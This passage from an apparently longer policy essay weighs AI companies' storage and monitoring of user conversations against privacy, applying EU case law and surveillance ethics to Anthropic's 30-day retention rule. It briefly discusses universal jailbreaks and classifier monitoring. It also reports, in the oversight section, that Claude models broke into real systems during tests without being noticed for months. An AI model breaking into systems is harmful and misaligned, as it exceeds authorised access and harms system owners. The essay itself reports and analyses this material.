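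Ćirković would start by mapping possible technologies so that researchers could identify the dangerous ones in advance and avoid them. He presents this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals and accepts that something like the panopticon might prove necessary if the world is unlucky enough. Testing AI models before release applies the same approach on a small scale, since what the developer learns can reduce the need to monitor users.

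Other critics are more worried about who would use these powers and when they would give them up. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, distinguish a direct, looming threat, such as an army at the border, from a risk, which is a condition that makes some future harm possible. Governments have traditionally justified emergency measures by pointing to threats, and if mere risks are enough, they will always be able to find one. Hobson and Corry also fear that powerful states could pursue their own interests in the name of humanity. They are less fair to Bostrom when they say he advocates extensive exceptional measures, because he leaves the overall verdict open.

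The distinction between threats and risks helps in judging AI companies. A user who asks for help spreading a virus through a particular city is a threat, and a new model that might be able to help such a user is a risk. A threat can justify reading one person's conversations, but if risks justify reading everyone's, the reading has no obvious stopping point.

*Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the danger that remedies for existential risk do more harm than good. It recommends that researchers state their moral and factual assumptions and make their judgements more democratic. A company could begin by publishing the estimates of *p*, *e* and *c* that it relies on, even if they are rough ranges, so that outsiders can challenge them.

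### Whose liberty, and whose safety?

All these methods assume that privacy and safety can be weighed against each other. Brookings' *Against a Crude Balance* observes that the image of balance is especially vivid in debates about surveillance, and that people tend to return to it even after rejecting it. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made the most influential criticism of this image in "Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance" (2003), an article about the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

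Waldron asked whose liberty people were proposing to give up, and for whose safety. He argued that most Americans kept their freedom while the government detained and questioned a minority, mainly Muslims and people from Arab countries, although politicians spoke as if everyone would lose a little freedom and become a little safer. A majority that makes itself safer this way is trading the minority's liberty for its own safety.

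Where people live can also affect what they think of security measures. Colgate University's *How does a country balance its national security with civil liberties* (2022) describes a cartoon map of Chicago on which people in a downtown neighbourhood plead for stronger police powers, while the ACLU denounces the idea from the suburbs. The suburban residents face little violence, so they risk little by defending freedom. Waldron's question can therefore be put to critics of a security measure as well as its supporters. A privacy campaigner who has no reason to fear an attack on the local hospital may undervalue the safety of people who do.

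The break-even formula uses an average, which hides these differences. If 100 million users each lose $5, the total loss is $500 million. The total is the same if 10,000 users each lose $50,000 because the company wrongly closes their accounts or reports them to the police. Few people would consider the two cases equal, as the formula does. Most would accept the first in return for a real gain in safety, but in the second they would want the company to make fewer mistakes or compensate the people it harmed.

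Waldron also questioned whether giving up liberty makes people safer at all. After an attack, the public may want the government to do something, and restrictions can satisfy that wish without preventing anything. He added that taking liberty from citizens gives more power to the state, which can itself endanger them. An AI company faces a similar temptation to reassure the public. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, for instance, a promise of more monitoring might have calmed people even if the monitoring would not have identified the attacker.

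### Rights as limits on trade-offs

A deeper objection is that some things should not be weighed at all. The philosopher Robert Nozick called rights "side constraints", meaning limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of even a good goal. For example, a doctor may not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. If people have a right to private thought and conversation, a company can't justify violating it merely by showing that the total benefit outweighs the harm.

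This doesn't make every form of monitoring wrong. *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* discusses Waldron's account of rights as constraints, which society may override only in special circumstances, mainly when necessary to protect the rights of others. People have a right not to be killed by an engineered virus, so safety can count as a right. But Waldron insists that even then, restricting liberty requires weightier and more structured arguments than supporters of a "new balance" usually give.

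The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1998) gives an example of what such an argument might look like. A technician at a television station is trapped under equipment that is giving him painful shocks. To free him at once, the station would have to interrupt a football match that millions of people are watching. Most people think the station should interrupt it however many viewers there are, because no viewer loses anything comparable to what he suffers. This approach involves comparing individuals' complaints instead of adding up small losses.

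Comparing individuals in this way favours brief automated checks for weapons. If a classifier scores a user's message and then discards it, that user has a much weaker complaint than someone who dies in an attack the classifier could have stopped. The comparison also makes careless enforcement hard to defend. If a company reports an innocent man to the police because a proper investigation would cost too much, it can't excuse this by saying that millions of customers pay slightly less for their subscriptions.

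One difficulty is that nobody knows in advance who the victims would be. In the earlier case, the yearly chance of a disaster is 5% and monitoring averts a tenth of the harm. If the disaster would kill one person in a thousand, monitoring lowers each person's yearly chance of dying by about 5 in a million. Measured by that small chance, each person's complaint about going without monitoring is small, and the case for overriding anybody's rights looks weaker. Philosophers disagree about whether to compare these small chances or the full losses of the people who would eventually suffer. For a disaster that would kill a great many people, it seems wrong to ignore the deaths just because nobody can name the victims yet.

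Nozick left open whether a person may violate rights to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror", and many philosophers who believe in rights allow such an exception. But if the mere possibility of catastrophe were enough, rights would not protect AI users at all, since there will always be a new model whose dangers nobody fully understands. The exception has to depend on evidence that there is a particular grave danger and that monitoring can prevent it. A company may have that evidence when it reads the conversation of someone who asked how to make a virus spread more easily, but not when it keeps a novelist's drafts for 30 days in case they turn out to matter.

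## What conditions should monitoring meet, and who should check them?

European courts have spent more than a decade on a similar problem. After the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, the EU made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications in case the police needed them later. Almost none of the people in those records were suspects, so the usual safeguard, a court order based on suspicion, wouldn't work. The courts developed other tests, most of which make sense for an AI company too.

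### What European courts require of governments

Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law that interferes with privacy must pursue a genuine public aim and be proportionate to it. Judges ask in turn whether the measure helps to achieve the aim (suitability), whether something less intrusive would work about as well (necessity), and whether its benefits outweigh the intrusion (proportionality in the narrow sense). A measure that fails any step fails the whole test, so even a very grave danger can't justify a measure if a less intrusive one would work about as well.

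The EU's Court of Justice applied these steps to the retention law in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). The law required companies to record who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said, and to keep the records for between six months and two years. The court held that storing such records interferes with privacy whether or not anyone looks at them. It accepted that the records could help to solve serious crimes, even though criminals could switch to channels that the law didn't reach. But it struck the law down because it went further than strictly necessary. The law covered everyone, including people with no link to crime and people bound by professional secrecy. Police didn't need approval from a court or independent body to see the records, and lawmakers had given no objective basis for how long the records were kept.

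The court allowed an exception in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). A state that faces a serious present or foreseeable threat to national security may order companies to keep everyone's records for a limited time. It may renew the order if the threat continues, but a court or independent body must be able to review the decision and overrule it. The state may also use software to analyse everyone's data during such a period, but a person must re-examine any match before the state acts against anyone. To fight serious crime, states may use narrower methods, such as ordering a company to preserve particular records once there is a reason to want them.

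A second *La Quadrature du Net* ruling, in 2024, concerned a French agency that traced people who shared copyrighted files. The court let the agency match internet addresses to names, even for fairly minor offences, provided that companies kept the addresses strictly separate from other data so that nobody could use them to reconstruct a person's private life. It also required an independent body to check the agency's software regularly, including how reliably it detected offences. No AI company has published such a check on its misuse classifiers.

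In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights examined how British intelligence intercepted communications in bulk, including the content of messages, and searched them. The court accepted that a state may do this, but held that safeguards must increase as the intrusion grows at each stage, from collection to searching, to reading by an analyst, to keeping and sharing the results. It found that Britain had violated the right to privacy because a minister had approved the interception instead of someone independent of the government, the warrant applications didn't include the categories of search terms, and analysts could search for a particular person without prior internal approval.

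An AI company's monitoring goes through nearly the same stages. Anthropic's published safeguards are most detailed for human review, but the British case suggests that the choice of what to scan for needs just as much control, because it determines whose conversations people will read.

### What carries over to companies

These rulings bind states and their laws, and don't directly govern what Anthropic may store. Some differences between a company and a state also favour the company. A company can't imprison anyone, and a business that disliked the storage rule could stay on older models or go to a competitor. A European who objected to the retention law couldn't avoid it by switching telephone companies, because they all had to obey it.

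In the United States, this difference gives companies a lot of freedom. As de Mello Barreto explains, the Fourth Amendment protects people from searches by the government, not by private firms. Federal law on electronic communications restricts access to users' messages, but it has exceptions for consent, the ordinary course of business and protecting the provider's rights and property. If Congress instead required AI companies to keep all conversations, courts might object. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected mobile phone location records partly because they reveal so much and cover so much of a person's life, and de Mello Barreto thinks that conversations with an assistant raise the same concerns. Anthropic could therefore introduce a rule simply by announcing it, even though courts might have struck down the same rule if Congress had enacted it.

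Companies have less freedom in Europe. In its 2023 ruling on Meta, the Court of Justice held that a company relying on "legitimate interests", as Anthropic and OpenAI do to prevent misuse, may process personal data only as far as is strictly necessary for those interests. The necessity test therefore applies to them through the GDPR, but the requirement that someone independent approve the monitoring in advance does not.

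Users may miss that requirement most. Courts demand it because an agency that wants information is a poor judge of how much it needs. The same is true of a company that wants information.

### Macnish's criteria

In "Just Surveillance?" (2014), the philosopher Kevin Macnish proposes an ethical test that applies no matter who is watching. He adapts it from just war theory, which sets out when a country may go to war and how it may fight. Before starting, the watcher should have a good enough cause, be motivated by it, have proper authority and declare the surveillance. The surveillance should be a last resort with a reasonable chance of success, and its benefits should be proportionate to its harms. Once it is under way, the methods should also be proportionate and should discriminate between appropriate targets and other people.

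Much of this matches the legal steps. Last resort is close to necessity, and chance of success is a stricter form of suitability. The criteria of intention and authority add most, since a measure can be useful and necessary but still be carried out for the wrong purpose or by someone without the right to do it.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule, test by test

The June 2026 rule affected users at organisations with zero-retention agreements, and a fair assessment of it has to include what Anthropic gained by storing their conversations.

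**Cause and intention.** Preventing an engineered epidemic or a major cyberattack is an excellent reason to look for misuse. Anthropic also promised not to use the stored business data to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety, but "safety" can cover a lot. The same announcement listed distillation alongside cyberattacks and biology among the dangers Anthropic's classifiers look for. Anthropic fears that copied models could spread without safeguards, which is a real safety concern, but stopping competitors also helps its business. A published list of grave harms would have made its intention easier to verify.

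**Suitability and chance of success.** Anthropic had a better argument here than critics usually admit. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for one on Fable 5 without success, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. Storage supports this aim because the classifiers force an attacker to try many times, and the stored record lets Anthropic see those attempts.

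Another reason to store chats is that a company that discovers a safeguard has failed can review only the chats it has kept. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with those safeguards, until April 2026. But 30 days of stored chats would have covered less than a tenth of that gap, so the need to review past failures doesn't explain why Anthropic chose 30 days.

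Critics of the rule can point out that no published attack came to light because of it, and that attackers can move to unmonitored models. That would be a serious objection under Macnish's criterion. The legal test is easier to pass, since the Court of Justice accepted in 2014 that a measure can be suitable even if some criminals evade it. The rule was suitable, though its chance of success remains unproven.

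**Necessity and last resort.** In June, neither company had a working way to connect suspicious requests without storing them in readable form. Anthropic also had some reason to think that zero-retention agreements could hide misuse, because of the virology platform it had banned.

That case, however, involved people who used Claude through an intermediary. A bank that has signed a contract and uses Claude only for its own staff is easier to hold responsible. Anthropic could have required storage only where a customer passes access on to others. It later made almost the same distinction in the temporary exemption that began in September. The exemption covers customers' internal use, but companies that build products on Claude must agree terms with Anthropic to offer the exemption to their own customers.

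The rule probably failed the necessity test for internal business use, though the case that it passed is much stronger for customers who resold access. Defenders can fairly answer that thieves steal credentials from banks too, and that a rule with exceptions takes longer to write and gives attackers something to exploit. But Anthropic made the exception anyway in September. The replacement didn't exist in June, but Anthropic chose the release date and could have begun designing it with customers earlier.

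**Proportionality.** The June rule was milder than the European retention law in several respects. It kept data for 30 days instead of at least six months, staff could not browse the data, and a log recorded any access. The harm it was meant to prevent could also be far worse than ordinary serious crime.

However, Anthropic stored the full content of conversations. The Court of Justice had found that the retention law left the core of the right to privacy intact partly because it did not cover content. Anthropic also made no exception for privileged legal material or medical records, an omission that the court had criticised. The people who lost the most privacy were often its customers' clients and patients. The time limit has also become less firm. In June, Anthropic promised to delete data after 30 days in almost all cases, but its November terms describe keeping it for "at least 30 days".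 This protects the safety team's access to data without setting the maximum that people need when a company stores their data.

Reasonable people will judge proportionality differently. Thirty days of locked storage seems defensible for a short list of catastrophic harms, but not for fraud, spam and copying, which the rule did not exclude.

Anthropic did well on declaration. It announced the rule publicly and explained its reasons, which is more than intelligence agencies did before 2013. It did badly on discrimination, because the rule covered all traffic on the models, regardless of suspicion. *Big Brother Watch* suggests that storing data in bulk can still be acceptable if controls at the later stages are strict enough, so this failure isn't decisive on its own. Authority is the hardest criterion for any company to meet. Anthropic has the right to run its own servers and write its own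 contracts, but it has a weaker claim to decide how much confidentiality lawyers' clients and hospital patients should give up to reduce a risk to the public.

### What outsiders can't judge

Some of these conclusions could change if Anthropic published more. Outsiders need to know how many cases it found only through storage, and how much of the misuse it found before June came through zero-retention customers. If much of that misuse did, the rule was more necessary than it appears.

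Whether 30 days is the right retention period also depends on how long a typical attack takes to become recognisable, which Anthropic could measure. If 90% of the patterns it has found emerged within a week, the other three weeks of storage add little, but if most take two months, 30 days is too short to catch them. Anthropic refers readers to a white paper on the threats that retention is meant to address, but a description of threats doesn't establish how often storage catches them. Nobody can say how much the rule burdened the people it covered without knowing how many stored conversations reviewers opened and what share they cleared.

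### What the company gains

Anthropic and OpenAI know more than anyone else about their models and the attacks on them, but they also have a stake in what conditions monitoring should meet and who should check that it does.

Anthropic has ruled out training on the business data stored under the 30-day rule, but consumers have less protection. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic may train its models on chats it has flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out of training. If that summary of the terms is right, a false flag lets the company train on chats that the user had withheld. Because conversations are valuable for training, this gives the company less incentive to reduce false flags, even if it never flags anyone to get their data.

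Monitoring also protects the company's lead over competitors. The blogger Zvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that, beyond distillation, Anthropic has taken measures to stop rivals from using the model for advanced machine-learning work that could help them train frontier models. A reviewer who finds a competitor's experiments in a flagged conversation learns something commercially useful, whatever the reason for the flag.

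Lawsuits give companies a reason to monitor users, because a company that can show it looked for danger may be in a better position after an attack. But stored conversations can become evidence against the company, as OpenAI found when a judge ordered most of the Tumbler Ridge logs unsealed. That gives companies a reason to delete data that might help victims.

None of this shows that Anthropic acted in bad faith in June. It expected to lose customers over the storage rule and introduced it anyway, which is fairly good evidence that it believed in the safety case. But a sincere company can overestimate how much data it needs, and if it expects a rule to lose it money, it can also drop that rule for the wrong reasons.

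### Who could check

**Internal boards** can see confidential material and act quickly. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. Zvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust may request an outside review of the company's risk report but did not do so for the August edition. He thinks it should at least do so next time. Social media has a more developed model in the Oversight Board, which Meta funds. The board's decisions on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations don't. A similar board for AI assistants could decide appeals against bans, but would have little power over a storage rule unless the company granted it.

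**Outside auditors** bring independence and technical skill. Anthropic already works with METR and with British and American government institutes, but these arrangements are for testing its models. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* found in late summer 2026 that neither company had published an independent audit of its new privacy design. OpenAI has since agreed to let outside assessors examine its monitoring systems. An auditor can establish whether a company follows its own rules and how often its flags are wrong, but has no particular authority to decide whether the rules are fair. A company that pays its auditor can also usually replace it.

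Outside checks are most clearly needed when a company has missed its own failures. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar noted that the earliest of the three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter concerns the company's own tests, not its customers, but a company that found a break-in by its own model only after a competitor's announcement can't expect people to assume that its monitoring of users works.

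Regulators can compel a company to answer questions about its monitoring. Under the GDPR, before a company processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, it must assess those risks and whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. It doesn't have to publish the assessment, but a data protection authority can demand it, order the company to delete data, and impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. These authorities understand privacy better than they understand jailbreaks, and a company could overwhelm them with technical claims. Britain addresses this problem in state surveillance by having a panel of technical advisers alongside the senior judges who must approve the most intrusive warrants.

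Courts are the most independent check on monitoring, but also the slowest. The EU's retention law had been in force for about eight years when the Court of Justice struck it down, and Britain had already replaced the law at issue in *Big Brother Watch* by the time that case was decided. Anthropic, by comparison, designated six covered models in five months. A court can award compensation to someone who lost an account unfairly, or set a principle that later rules must follow, but it can't supervise a policy that changes every quarter.

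It would be reasonable for the company to propose what to look for, since it knows the attacks. An independent body with legal and technical members would approve new categories of search and any renewal of bulk storage. Regulators would have the power to enforce the body's decisions, and individuals could still go to court. This would be slower than letting the company decide, which is a drawback in an emergency, so the company could act at once against a new danger and seek approval within, say, two weeks.

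### Duties already in force

Current AI laws are clearer about requiring companies to look for danger than about limiting how they do it. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A company could cite them to justify monitoring after release, but they don't require it to store everyone's conversations, and the Act leaves the GDPR's protections in place.

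Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. If misuse of stored conversations created such a danger, that protection might help bring it to light. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required reports within 72 hours. De Mello Barreto noted that such reporting duties don't oblige a company to monitor its users.

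California's general privacy law is more relevant to storage. It lets businesses keep personal information only as far as is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which they collected it, although it makes allowances for security. This standard is close to the European test and could give a state regulator grounds to ask why a company needs to keep data for 30 days, and what the extra days achieve.

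The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, has made Anthropic publish some figures on moderation and complaints. Anthropic (2026) says these figures cover only certain features of Claude.ai.

### Keeping a temporary measure temporary

A company that monitors people because it doesn't yet understand its model should expect to stop, or at least monitor less, once it understands the model. Anthropic has set no date for doing either. The temporary exemption from storage does have an end date on Amazon's platforms, and the storage rule will continue after the exemption expires there.

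An end date for monitoring helps only if someone has to produce evidence when it arrives. The US government based its bulk collection of telephone records on a section of the Patriot Act of 2001 that was originally due to expire in 2005, but Congress extended it several times. When the section was due to expire again in June 2015, Congress had to make another decision. This time, the oversight board's independent and critical report gave lawmakers a reason to change course, and they ended bulk collection by the government.

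A rule allowing an AI company to store user data in bulk could lapse after six months unless an outside body confirmed that the storage had revealed serious misuse that classifiers alone had missed. It could also lapse once an equally capable model was freely available to download. The deadline would have to apply to bulk storage itself rather than to each model, because otherwise the company could reset it with every release.

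The table compares what the two companies provided in late 2026 with what such a review would need.

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End date for storage | None for the 30-day rule | None stated for its 30-day logs |
| Evidence required for renewal | None stated | None stated |
| Counts of flags and wrong flags | Bans, appeals and successful appeals, but not flags or human reviews | Some totals, including police referrals, but not flags or wrong flags |
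| Harms averted | Selected cases | Selected cases |
| Record of who opened conversations | Internal log that reviewers can't alter; eligible organisations can get access logs of their own | None described in its moderation policy |
| Appeals | Yes, decided by the company | Yes, decided by the company |

Anthropic could easily fill one of these gaps by publishing how many misuse cases came from real-time classifiers, from stored conversations and from outside tips. It already publishes a breakdown by detection method for child sexual abuse material. Of its 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching known images and 2,018 from a classifier that recognises new ones.

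Measuring wrong flags would take more work, but not a great deal. An auditor could read a random sample of about 400 flagged conversations and estimate the share that were harmless to within about five percentage points. Reading those private conversations would be a small intrusion compared with the harm of never knowing how many people the system wrongly flags.

"Harms averted" is harder to measure, because nobody can observe an attack that didn't happen. A company that needs impressive numbers to renew a rule will also be tempted to count every closed account as a prevented attack. It would be more honest to report how far each project had advanced when the company stopped it, and to let an outsider check a sample of the case files.

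Appeals matter so much because a person is unlikely to review every ban carefully beforehand. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Spending five minutes on each would have required roughly 650 full-time reviewers every day of the week. Many were probably spam accounts, but it is very unlikely that a person carefully examined every case before the ban. The Court of Justice requires such a review when a state acts on an automated match.

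Users filed 398,000 appeals in that period and won 42,000, or nearly 11%, up from a few per cent in earlier half-years. The increase could mean that the bans became less accurate or that the reviews became fairer. Users appealed only about one ban in 29.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) promises less to people who want to appeal. The company "may" tell users what they did and why it acted, and it warns that misuse of the complaints process can itself lead to action. At the least, a banned user should get the reason, a decision on the appeal from someone who wasn't involved in the ban, and a way to take the dispute outside the company. De Mello Barreto would also give people a right to sue when someone improperly accesses or shares their data. If the law set a minimum payment, this right would help even those who can't prove they lost money. It would also put some of the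 cost of careless monitoring on the company that chose to monitor.
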